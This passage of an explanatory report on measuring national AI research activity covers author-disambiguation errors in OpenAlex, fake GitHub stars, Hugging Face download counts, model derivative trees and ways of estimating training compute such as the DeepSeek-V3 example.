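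Author disambiguation means working out which papers were written by the same person. A program starts with papers that carry the same or a similar name, then looks for further evidence that one person wrote them. According to *Quantifying gender imbalance in East Asian academia* (2023), OpenAlex used authors' publication records, their citation patterns and, where they had one, their ORCID, a free personal identifier that researchers can register and attach to their papers. The program gives a single author number to papers that seem to be by the same person.

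The program can merge several people into one profile or split one person's work among several. Both errors happen with names from all over the world. Borrego and Urbano found that the work of Claudia Goldin, a Nobel laureate in economics, was split among three profiles, even though OpenAlex used her as an example on its homepage.

Merging different authors' records is a particular problem with Chinese names. Many people share a few surnames, and given names written with different characters become identical in the Latin alphabet. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) tested a disambiguation method that had 100% precision with Chinese characters and 95.3% with Latin letters. Subject and affiliation also help less in a crowded field like AI, where two people called Wei Zhang may work on the same subject at the same university.

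Paid databases also have ambiguous author names. *Does the Web of Science Accurately Represent Chinese Scientific Performance?* (2018) describes a project using Web of Science and a Chinese database in which researchers had to sort out 120,953 ambiguous records of Chinese authors by hand. Even in the Chinese database, which kept the original characters, some authors had the same name.

For well-known AI researchers, the results can be much better. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed people who had published at the machine-learning conferences ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012. In a check of 100 OpenAlex profiles, 96 contained only the right person's papers. However, the check did not cover missing papers, and fewer Chinese scientists took part in those conferences then than now. On a larger benchmark, OpenAlex scored about 0.82 on a measure that combines precision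 and recall, where 1 is perfect.

These errors distort counts of a country's AI researchers. Suppose two countries have 1,000 researchers each, and the program splits 50 people in each country into two profiles. It also merges 200 people into 20 profiles in the first country, where more people share names, but only 20 people into 10 profiles in the second. The first country will appear to have 870 researchers and the second 1,040. If everyone wrote ten papers, the first country's researchers will also appear about 20% more productive than the second's.

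Merged profiles can distort both country totals and migration data. If an analyst assigns each profile to the country where it has the most papers, a Xiaohong Chen in Canada may disappear from Canada's total without adding to China's. If the analyst instead follows the profile's affiliations over time, the profile will look like one person who keeps moving between continents.

The 2023 study of East Asian academia found 40.1 million authors in OpenAlex and linked 7.7 million of them to institutions in China. The China figure could be too low if OpenAlex merged different people into one author record, or too high if it split one person into several, and we can't tell which from the total alone. Counts of papers by country are more reliable because they depend on the affiliations listed on each paper, not on correctly identifying each author.

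### Are the paid databases better for AI?

The comparisons so far mostly cover journals, but much of the important work in AI appears at conferences or as preprints. Web of Science's core collection does not include preprints. Scopus has added 2.64 million preprints from seven servers since 2021 and also covers conferences extensively. OpenAlex includes preprints from many sources.

Conference papers have been harder to find in OpenAlex since its Walden rebuild. For works from 2018 to 2024, Haupka counted 42% fewer records labeled "conference" after the rebuild than before. Many of the papers may still be there under another label, but an analyst who filtered for "conference" before and after the rebuild might mistake the change for a sharp drop in AI conference papers.

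Some journals are also nearly absent from OpenAlex. For 2020 to 2025, Lovakov and Sterligov found 2,022 papers from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in Scopus and 91 in OpenAlex. OpenAlex may include other versions of the missing papers, such as preprints. If so, a count of all AI papers would miss fewer papers than a count by journal.

Analysts can get around some of these gaps without paying. Li and colleagues chose 13 leading AI conferences and combined the paper lists in DBLP, a free computer-science bibliography, with citation data from OpenAlex, so they didn't have to rely on OpenAlex's conference labels. This gave them 106,622 papers from 2000 to 2024. For preprints, the COMET project has trained a small language model to extract authors' affiliations from arXiv papers. Its results cover everything on arXiv up to December 2025 and are free to download.

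Scopus is still a useful check on journals and institutions. But none of these studies compared the three databases on AI conference papers and preprints, so there is little evidence that a subscription would give a better picture of the field as a whole.

### When the papers themselves are the problem

A database can describe a paper accurately and still mislead its users if the research is fake. Paper mills are businesses that produce fraudulent papers and sell places in the author list. Richardson, Hong and colleagues estimated in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (2025) that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, while the whole literature took about 15 years to double. Their estimate covers science in general, so it can't show how many AI papers are fake.

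The paid databases have some protection against unreliable journals because they choose which journals to include and can remove them. Clarivate dropped more than 50 from Web of Science in 2023, and in June 2024 it dropped another 17 over suspected citation manipulation and editorial misconduct. OpenAlex doesn't screen journals this way. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado describe a 2025 test that used a sample of 400 journals from a commercial list of predatory titles, which typically charge authors and provide little or no real peer review. OpenAlex contained 36.5% of the sample, which suggests that it contains 6,300 to 8,200 such journals in total.

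Citations are also open to abuse. Authors or journals can agree to cite each other, and some citations appear in an article's metadata but not in the article itself. Borrego and Urbano describe an investigation of three journals from one publisher, which found that at least 9% of the references registered with Crossref did not appear in the articles. Databases that rely on Crossref, including OpenAlex, can copy and count these references.

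AI-written text is harder to interpret, because a researcher may use a chatbot to polish the English in a sound paper. In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of sentences written by AI in more than two million biomedical papers. From 2021 to 2024, that share rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so the 2021 figures are probably mostly false positives, and the increases are more reliable than the levels.

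Authors whose use of AI grew most also tended to publish slightly more than others. This doesn't prove that AI caused the difference, but if it did, paper counts would rise even without more research. Counts might rise fastest in countries such as China, where AI-written text increased about three times as much as in the Netherlands.

arXiv has already changed its rules. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not first passed peer review, after a flood of submissions, many of them written with AI. A drop in AI surveys on arXiv after that month may therefore reflect the new rule and not a loss of interest. Walden arrived in OpenAlex a month later, so a chart of AI papers that runs through late 2025 may contain two breaks that have nothing to do with how much research people did.

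### What the free records are good for

Free publication records are safest for tracking broad trends, as long as every year in the series comes from the same download. If an analyst adds new figures to a series saved in 2025, an apparent change in research activity may come from OpenAlex's corrections to its data. OpenAlex advises anyone who keeps a copy to reload the whole catalogue after the 2026 affiliation update.

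Rankings of large institutions are also fairly reliable, at least in Germany and in good journals. Lovakov and Sterligov warn that results could be very different for less established journals and for institutions in developing countries. Exact counts are less reliable, even in their sample. In 2025, only 56% of the institutions had an OpenAlex count within 10% of their Scopus count, so funding per paper would give many of them noticeably different sums depending on the database.

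If a database fails to recognize a small institution's name, it can miss all of that institution's papers. In the sample, OpenAlex credited the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology with no papers, while Scopus credited it with 159. OpenAlex can also credit an institution with papers that belong to others. In a study from before Walden, a French researcher checked the papers that OpenAlex assigned to the engineering school École des Ponts and found that 24% belonged to other institutions. Such errors could easily make a small AI laboratory or start-up look twice as active as it is, or leave it out entirely.

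Claims about individuals need checking by hand, ideally against the person's ORCID record or their own list of publications. OpenAlex accepts corrections but can be slow to act on them. One request from August 2025 was still open three months later.

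## What do public code and model repositories show?

Some AI work is released as software long before anyone describes it in a paper, and some is never written up at all. Publication databases miss that work, so analysts also monitor GitHub, which hosts code, and Hugging Face, which hosts trained models. Both sites show new uploads immediately, but much of the activity they record is unrelated to research.

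### What GitHub records

Developers on GitHub keep each project in a repository, which stores its files and every saved change. Four counts appear most often in studies of AI.

| Count | What somebody did | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Clicked a button to bookmark or praise a project | It takes one click, and the person may never use the project |
| Fork | Copied the repository to their own account | Many people never change their copy |
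| Commit | Saved a set of changes | Fixing a typo counts as much as adding a new training method |
| Contributor | Made at least one commit under a given name | One person may use several names |

Even real GitHub stars are a weak guide to how much a project is used. Earlier studies cited in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found only a moderate correlation between the two.

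GitHub's API gives the current state of any public repository, including its stars and open issues. It limits how many requests a user can make and returns nothing for repositories that no longer exist. GH Archive, a free log of public events on GitHub, keeps a record of each star, fork and upload even after the repository is gone. In January 2025 it held 326 million stars and 6.7 billion other events, according to He and colleagues. It does not store the code, so an analyst can learn that a deleted project had 500 stars but not what the program did.

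The GitHub Innovation Graph is easier to use but coarser. Each quarter, GitHub publishes national totals for measures such as developers, repositories and pushes (uploads of one or more commits). The totals cover all software, so a rise could come from web design as easily as from AI.

None of these sources identifies research. ETO's ORCA tool (Open-source software Research and Community Activity) tries to do so by finding links between papers and code. According to ETO's documentation, a program searches papers for GitHub addresses and repositories' README files for paper identifiers. ORCA assigns each repository to research fields based on the subjects of the linked papers, and takes most of its activity figures from GH Archive and GitHub's API. It normally includes a field only if at least ten projects are each linked to at least three of the field's papers. For AI safety, CSET staff instead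 picked the projects by hand in early 2023.

ORCA misses a link if a paper mentions the code only in its main text and ETO has just the title and abstract. It also misses software that researchers use indirectly, such as a library for fast arithmetic that might run inside every project in a field without any paper citing it. The documentation dates from July 2023 and describes only occasional updates, so users should check how recent a chart's data is before interpreting its last few months.

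### Where are the developers?

Stanford HAI counted 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub in 2025, up from 1,549 in 2011. Among projects with at least ten stars, the US share fell from nearly 80% to 31.7% over the same period. In 2025 Europe had 24.5%, China 11% and India 5.2%. American projects still attract more attention than their number would suggest, with 30 million of the roughly 70 million stars in Stanford HAI's regional totals, or 43%. Chinese projects have 13%.

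These shares depend on knowing where developers live. Earlier editions of the AI Index used IP addresses, which identify a user's internet connection. Many developers in China use VPNs, services that route their traffic through another country, so the method often put them in the wrong place. Stanford HAI now uses the location on people's GitHub profiles for China and Hong Kong, but still uses IP addresses for everywhere else.

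The new rule can assign developers to the wrong country. A developer in Shenzhen who leaves the location blank and uses a VPN may appear to be in Singapore or California, while a student in Toronto who typed "Hangzhou" years ago may count toward China's total. Without an estimate of how common these cases are, it is hard to tell whether the new figure for China is too high or too low for the developers who use GitHub. The new series also can't be reliably joined to one from an earlier edition.

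Better location data would not help count projects that developers post only on Gitee or GitCode. An analyst could count the projects on those sites separately, but adding them to the GitHub total would count some projects twice, because developers can post the same code on several sites.

### Six million suspicious stars

Merchants openly sell GitHub stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. StarScout, a program by He and colleagues, looks for signs of such sales. They ran it on GH Archive records from July 2019 to December 2024.

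StarScout looks for throwaway accounts, which star a single repository and do almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that star the same repositories at about the same time. To find these groups, it searches for sets of at least 50 accounts and ten repositories in which each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. Strangers often star the same project in the same month, but a group of accounts is unlikely to overlap this much across ten projects by chance. Facebook had used the same algorithm to find fake likes.

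Together the two searches flagged 6.0 million stars in 26,254 repositories. Sellers' accounts also star famous projects to look normal, so a suspicious star doesn't show that the project's owner paid for it. The researchers therefore kept only repositories that had at least one month in which suspected fakes numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of that month's stars. Suspected fakes also had to exceed 10% of the repository's stars overall. That left 3.81 million stars, 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts. The six million in the paper's title is the count before this filter and is too high an estimate of the stars that owners bought.

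Outsiders can't tell for certain which stars are fake, so the researchers tested StarScout indirectly. To estimate recall, they used a known network of 847 repositories that spread malware with the help of suspicious stars. StarScout found 688 of them, or 81%, and 76% of the accounts involved. For precision, they checked how many flagged repositories had since disappeared from GitHub. About 90% had, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%.

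These checks are convincing for malware but less so for AI projects. The recall test contained only malware, and GitHub has more reason to delete a program that steals passwords than a start-up's code with an inflated star count. Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Of the 580 surviving repositories that the researchers sorted by hand, 96 were about AI. Many of those accompanied academic papers or promoted products built on language models.

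Scaling up from that sample gives roughly 270 surviving AI projects with suspected campaigns, about 0.1% of the 206,880 with ten or more stars. Large purchases of fake stars have therefore probably had little effect on the AI Index total. Small purchases could have inflated it more without being detected, because StarScout ignores any repository with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, and a project needs only ten stars to be counted.

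Lists of popular projects are more vulnerable to fake stars than totals are. Of the 78 repositories flagged for fake stars that reached GitHub's Trending page, 25 concerned AI. Their owners probably benefited only briefly. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars, and after two months the association turned negative.

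### Who wrote the commit?

Analysts have used commits as a rough measure of human effort, because a person had to write each change. Coding agents make this measure less reliable. They use a language model to write, test and save code with little supervision, and one engineer can run several at once.

The name on a commit doesn't reliably show who did the work, because an engineer can set up an AI agent to commit under its own name or the engineer's. ORCA identifies contributors by name, and its documentation describes no step to remove bots or agents. An agent using its own name would therefore look like a new and very active contributor, while one using the engineer's name would inflate the engineer's apparent output.

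Suppose four developers make 100 commits a month between them. A year later two have left, the others use agents, and the project makes 400 commits a month. A chart of commits would show activity quadrupling, even though the number of developers had halved. The software may well be improving faster, but the chart can't show that, because the same code could take many commits or one, depending on whether the agent is set to commit after every small step or only at the end.

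Commits still show that a project is active and when its files changed. They are now hard to defend as a measure of how many people are working or how much work they do, especially in comparisons with years before agents became common. The same doubt applies to Stanford HAI's count of 5.6 million projects, because an agent can create a repository as easily as it can write a commit.

Reading the code avoids the need to know whether a person or an agent wrote it. For example, developers who spotted the name "MODEL1" in DeepSeek's FlashMLA library learned something about the company's plans.

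### What counts as a download?

Hugging Face (2026) reports that it grew to 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025. About half of the models have fewer than 200 total downloads, so any ranking by downloads describes a small minority of uploaded models.

A model may consist of many files, so counting each one would inflate the download total. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts only requests for certain files, by default a small settings file such as config.json. It counts every request for these files, including HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching its contents, so a program that only checks whether its copy is current can register as a download. For datasets, the site merges all requests from one IP address within five minutes, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*. The page on models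 does not mention merging requests.

The download count can also be too low. According to a reply in the user forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, software that fetches only a model's weights and skips the settings file adds nothing to the count. In another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users reported that supposedly cumulative totals had fallen. These are isolated reports, but an analyst who subtracts one day's total from the next should expect an occasional negative number.

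Automated requests are the larger problem. Automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download a small model called OPT-125M that hardly anyone uses for anything else. A company that starts a fresh copy of its software many times a day may download the same model each time. Coding agents are also becoming a source of requests, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes a report Hugging Face published that August. By then, no model from 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded. Old models can stay near the top for years because existing scripts keep downloading them.

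### Cleaning the counts

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had access to Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 851,000 models with 2.2 billion downloads. For their rankings, they counted a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation, reasoning that most later requests come from outdated software.

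The one-year rule removes real use along with the noise, since a firm may have good reasons to keep an older model. It also changes the results a great deal. Text-generation models received 20% of downloads in 2025 in one of Longpre and colleagues' tables and 42% in Stanford HAI's AI Index, which used data from the same project. Models that sort text or prepare it for search received 23% in the table and 3% in the AI Index. Stanford HAI probably applied the one-year rule, which would remove old but heavily requested models such as Google's BERT.

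To get details that uploaders often leave out, such as training methods, the researchers also paid trained annotators to label every model that had ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks. These 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of the filtered downloads. Hugging Face's own 2026 summary gives the same percentage for "the top 200 most downloaded models", which seems to be a misreading. It makes downloads look much more concentrated than they were, because the models in the weekly top 200 changed over the five years.

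Longpre and colleagues assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters. To protect privacy, they did not look up where individual users lived.

| Share of downloads in a model's first year | June 2020 to August 2025 | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users, no country assigned | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
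| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |

China has overtaken the United States in downloads of newer models, but by only 1.3 percentage points, and almost 58% of the downloads are not assigned to a country. The evidence that China's share has grown is much stronger than the evidence that it now leads, because its share for newer models was nearly three times its share over the whole period.

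Among developers of newer models, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had 4.6%. The leader, with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. The table counts downloads of its Qwen versions under an online group instead of China, so Longpre and colleagues also made charts that count downloads under the original developer. Both methods are reasonable, but the first shows who distributes models and the second shows whose research people use.

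News coverage gave China a far bigger lead than the paper did. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* used data from the same project to report 2.7 billion downloads for China, or 44.2%, compared with 27.9% for the United States. China's total alone exceeds the 2.2 billion downloads in the paper. The most likely explanation is that the article used the project's public dashboard, which relies on Hugging Face's public counts, so it can't exclude repeated downloads by the same user. Anyone quoting a share should say whether it comes from the paper or the dashboard.

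### Counting only the models that matter

The ATOM Project, which campaigns for more open models from the United States, also reduces the noise by following only language models that its staff consider important. An update in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* covered 1,152 of them and found China ahead on every measure of adoption. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) combined downloads with the number of models derived from each original and its share of paid use on other companies' servers. They found that Chinese models overtook Western ones in the summer of 2025 and have since extended their lead.

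The project has an interest in showing that the United States is behind, and its staff choose which models to count. Still, its result agrees with Longpre and colleagues, who counted hundreds of thousands of models and filtered them differently. China's rise is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of either method alone, although both rely heavily on Hugging Face.

Model size also distorts download counts. Small models run on cheap hardware and attract many more downloads. According to The AI Wire, models under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads. To adjust for this, Lambert (2026) divides a model's downloads by the median for the ten most downloaded models of similar size in *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)*. If that median is 200,000, a new model with 300,000 downloads scores 1.5. A large model with 300,000 downloads may score higher than a tiny one with three million,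 which is a fairer comparison if the question is which models developers choose for the computing power they have.

Hugging Face rightly advises researchers not to rely on download counts for fine rankings or absolute comparisons, but most headlines about who is winning don't follow this advice.

### Family trees

Developers usually adapt an existing language model rather than train one from scratch. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, or quantize it, which means storing its parameters less precisely to save memory. On Hugging Face, they can name the original as the "base model", and programs can use these declarations to draw a family tree of models.

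The tree can be incomplete or wrong because it relies on uploaders' declarations, and an uploader may leave the field blank or name the wrong parent. Tests on the weights can sometimes reveal an undeclared ancestor. For their 2,875 models, Longpre and colleagues had annotators search model descriptions, papers and code for the parent. They counted a model as derived only if it started from another model's weights, not if it just shared a design. About 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps from the original.

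Qwen now has the largest family of derivative models. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's August 2026 report, gives 151,448 Qwen derivatives, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. Meta's models have about 58,000, based on the report's figure that Qwen has 2.6 times as many. Between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared every day from January to July 2026, so more than a quarter of the family was less than eight months old.

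Alibaba's own count is twice as high, at more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). It may include models on other sites, or models that don't declare a parent. Fortune also reported three billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, more than the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues counted for all developers over five years. Use has certainly grown since then, but different counting rules probably account for much of the gap. Hugging Face's count of derivatives is better for comparing companies because the same rule applies to all of them.

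A large family shows that many people found a model convenient to build on. This may be as much because of its licence or range of sizes as its quality. Some derivatives take very little work but count as much as a medical model that took a team months to train. Unsloth, a community account, publishes quantized and ready-to-train versions of popular models in bulk, and Hugging Face ranks it as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. If a hobbyist fine-tunes Unsloth's version of a Qwen model, the result counts only toward Unsloth in a tally of direct children, but toward both Unsloth and Qwen in a tally of all descendants.

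### The end of Papers with Code

Neither GitHub nor Hugging Face shows whether a method works better than earlier ones. Papers with Code, a free website that started in 2018, provided this information. It linked each paper to its code and its benchmark scores. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) recounts that the site joined Facebook's AI division in 2019 with a promise to stay neutral, open and free. Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut it down in July 2025.

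The old Papers with Code address now leads to Hugging Face's page of trending papers. Volunteers saved a copy of the data, and Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* has about 300,000 links between papers and code, along with the tables of scores. López-Moreno and colleagues say that the links contributed by third parties did not survive, but the archive's size suggests that many did. The archive has received no new entries since the closure, so it is useful for studying the field's history but less and less so for following current work.

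While the site was running, an analyst could start from a benchmark, see which method held the record in a given year, open the paper to find the authors' institutions, and check whether anyone else had reimplemented the method. This combined papers, code and benchmark scores, which are each weak evidence alone. A paper's results can be exaggerated, code can fail to reproduce them, and a score without a paper or code may be impossible to check. ORCA also used the site to link articles to repositories, so it lost a source of new links when the site closed.

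Hugging Face offered to continue the service, but López-Moreno and colleagues point out that its benchmark pages accept only models available on its site that work with its testing software. Papers with Code accepted results from anywhere. An academic method with code on GitHub but no model on Hugging Face therefore cannot appear in the new tables.

In May 2026 Niels Rogge, who works at Hugging Face, launched a successor to Papers with Code at a nearly identical address, paperswithcode.co. Rogge (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, reported about 3,000 benchmark results after the first week. AI programs read each paper and add its subject, code and scores. The site also accepts work from outside arXiv, such as DeepSeek's V4 report, which Rogge said was not on arXiv in late May. Its absence then fits the report's June arXiv identifier better than the April submission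 date.

In *Reviving Papers with Code*, a post on the forum Hacker News, Rogge wrote that he was checking the results himself and had so far included only influential papers that he knew held records. This is a sensible way to list the best current methods, but the list is a poor sample of research as a whole because it leaves out methods that did not set a record.

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) shows how much a central record of scores could help. The study used a small open-weight model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks, such as molecules or social connections. Researchers in this area show that a new method is better by comparing it with older methods, called baselines. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one baseline had a significantly better score in another paper that was already public. In 38.5% of such cases, using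 the better score would have closed at least half of the gap between the baseline and the best known result. Many reported advances were therefore probably smaller than they looked.

The closure did not cause this, since the sample includes papers from before July 2025. Ritzert also acknowledges that his program may sometimes have compared results from different test conditions, and a paper with many baselines has more chances to fail. But outdated scores were less common for one group of datasets whose maintainers keep a public table by hand, which suggests that such tables help. They are also getting easier to build, as processing the whole collection took about three days on two data-centre processors.

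### Research, engineering or adoption?

Downloads mostly measure adoption, with a delay. Longpre and colleagues found that new models were on average much larger than the ones people downloaded, and estimated that models of a given size may come into wide use more than a year after they are first built. Adoption is also a weak indicator of who is doing the best research. The Interconnects update that put China ahead on every adoption measure argued that the United States could still have the smartest open models in 2026.

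Commits, forks and derivatives reflect engineering more closely than research. They show people building, repairing and repackaging software, and much of that work starts only after the research is finished. Stars measure attention, which a tutorial can attract as easily as a discovery.

Analysts can still learn about research from repositories by examining what the models contain. In Longpre and colleagues' labelled sample, the share of downloads going to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each piece of text, was seven times as high in 2025 as before. For quantized models it was five times as high. These figures show research ideas spreading into products. Analysts could track DeepSeek's mHC in the same way, by counting later models with several parallel streams in their configuration files. Unlike a count of papers about mHC, this would show whether other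 developers found the technique worth using.

The method covers only what developers choose to release. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 80 were released without their training code, so none of these figures include the work of training them.

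## What can be learned from a released model itself?

Even when a developer keeps its training code private, outsiders can use the released model and its documentation to estimate how much computation the training took, test what the model can do, and look for signs that it began as a copy of another model. Some of the results are exact counts, but others could be wrong by a factor of 30.

### Two formulas for training compute

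Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute has generally produced better models, and chips are expensive, so training compute roughly indicates the size of the effort behind a model. Epoch AI's free database covered more than 3,700 models in late November 2026, according to its *AI scaling* page. Its *Data on AI Models* (2025) offers the whole table as a daily download, which anyone may reuse with credit.

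Some developers publish their training compute. For the rest, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, gives two main formulas, which for language models are:

- Compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The first formula gives the number of operations that training requires. A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, a model performs one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. If the developer went through the data several times, the analyst multiplies the result by the number of passes.

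The second formula estimates training compute from the hardware used. Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves. Large training runs typically reach 30–50%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. One sentence from a developer can be enough for an estimate. OpenAI wrote that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days on V100 chips. Epoch AI multiplied this by the chip's peak of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, and got 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

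Epoch AI prefers the first formula when it has the details, since the second usually involves guessing the utilisation.

### Trying both on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about V3, the predecessor of V4, for outsiders to compare the two formulas. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters belong in the formula:

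6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An analyst who used all 671 billion would get an answer 18 times too high.

The report also says that pre-training, the main stage, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. That is about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The implied utilisation depends on the chip's peak speed, for which analysts have used different figures.

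| Assumed peak, in operations per second | Reason for the assumption | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 16-bit arithmetic | 34% |
| 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 8-bit arithmetic, slower version of the H800 | 23% |
| 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 8-bit, faster version, minus the parts of each chip reserved for communication | 20% |
| 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 8-bit, faster version | 17% |

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* uses the second row. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* assumes that DeepSeek had the faster version. *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified*, a page on a personal website, makes the deduction for communication. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit format, so the true figure is probably around 20%, which is low for a large run.

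If DeepSeek had published its chip-hours but not its parameters or tokens, an analyst using Epoch AI's peak speed and a typical utilisation of 30–50% would have estimated 4.3 to 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.3 to 2.2 times the result of the first formula. With the faster chip, the estimate could have been 2.9 times that result. Errors of this size are tolerable in a chart of AI's history, where compute varies by many orders of magnitude, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two models trained with similar amounts of compute.

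The first formula gives a slightly low result for V3 because it leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. *How DeepSeek Did It* gives a fuller count of 250 billion operations per token, compared with the formula's 222 billion. The fuller count would bring the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's hardware paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), calculates utilisation in two ways, one counting every pair of tokens in the attention step and the other counting only the pairs the model needs. Utilisation figures from different developers can therefore be compared only if they use the same method.

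### What the V3 check can and cannot catch

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. The low figure surprised many people, and some suspected that DeepSeek had used more chip time than it admitted. The calculation makes this less likely, because twice as many hours would mean utilisation of only about 11%. Epoch AI argued that the real puzzle was why the run had been so expensive, and suggested that much of the time went on moving data between chips. V3 splits its parameters into "experts" that sit on different chips, so almost every token has to be sent from one chip to another.

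But both inputs to the check came from DeepSeek. Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters because the weights are public. Epoch AI did this from the configuration file by multiplying 58 layers, 256 experts per layer, three tables of parameters per expert, and 2,048 by 7,168 entries per table. The product is about 654 billion, which leaves a plausible remainder for the other parts of a 671-billion-parameter model.

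The number of training tokens is much harder to confirm because the weights contain no record of it. If DeepSeek had trained on 30 trillion tokens in the reported hours, utilisation would have been about 46%, which is normal, so the check would not have revealed that the compute estimate was only half the true figure.

DeepSeek's next model, R1, shows how accurate an estimate can be when the developer leaves out one of the inputs. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, having it attempt problems and learn from the answers that earned rewards. The paper didn't state how many questions the model attempted at each step, so Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, as in earlier DeepSeek work. From this, it estimated 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for the first round and guessed that the chip time cost about $1 million overall. DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000, according to Jacobs's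 *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. If both figures cover the same work, Epoch AI's was 3.4 times too high. Epoch AI had warned that the number of questions was its largest source of uncertainty and could easily have been half as large.

### Estimates from test scores, and their error grades

Many companies disclose neither their training data nor their chip-hours. For some of their models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it plots the scores of models with known compute against that compute and fits an S-shaped curve. It then reads off the compute at which the curve matches the score of the model in question. The estimate is more reliable when many benchmarks give similar results, or when there is also information about the developer's hardware. Epoch AI used this method on 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o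 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a study of Chinese computing trends.

The method assumes that the undisclosed model used its compute about as efficiently as the others. That assumption would have failed for V3 if the curve had been based on Llama models. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 but did significantly worse on benchmarks, so the curve would have put V3's compute far too high. Epoch AI tries to limit the curve to models of similar efficiency, but an analyst can only guess at the efficiency of a model whose training is secret. The estimates also can't be used to study whether compute improves scores, because they already assume that it does. The database marks them so that users can filter them out.

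Every entry has a grade for its uncertainty. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the grades have stood for 90% confidence intervals since June 2024, so about one true value in ten should fall outside its range.

| Grade | Possible error, up or down | Range for an entry of 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | The developer's own figure, or hardware data with only the utilisation missing |
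| Likely | 10 times | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | Hardware data with further gaps |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Leaks, test scores, or guesses about training time and chips |

Epoch AI rounds the last factor to 30 on the database's front page. GPT-4 has the lowest grade because its estimate relies on secondhand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. Estimates for small models can be uncertain too. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported training it on one chip for a week but didn't say which number format they used, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

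A grade covers the parameter count, the training data size and the compute. It reflects whichever is least certain, so a poor grade doesn't always mean that the compute figure is uncertain.

People who rank models by compute often ignore the grades. Two entries graded Speculative might differ by a factor of ten. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the model with the lower entry still has about a 22% chance of having used more compute. Chip sales data and satellite images can sometimes narrow the range, at greater expense.

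### From test scores to rankings

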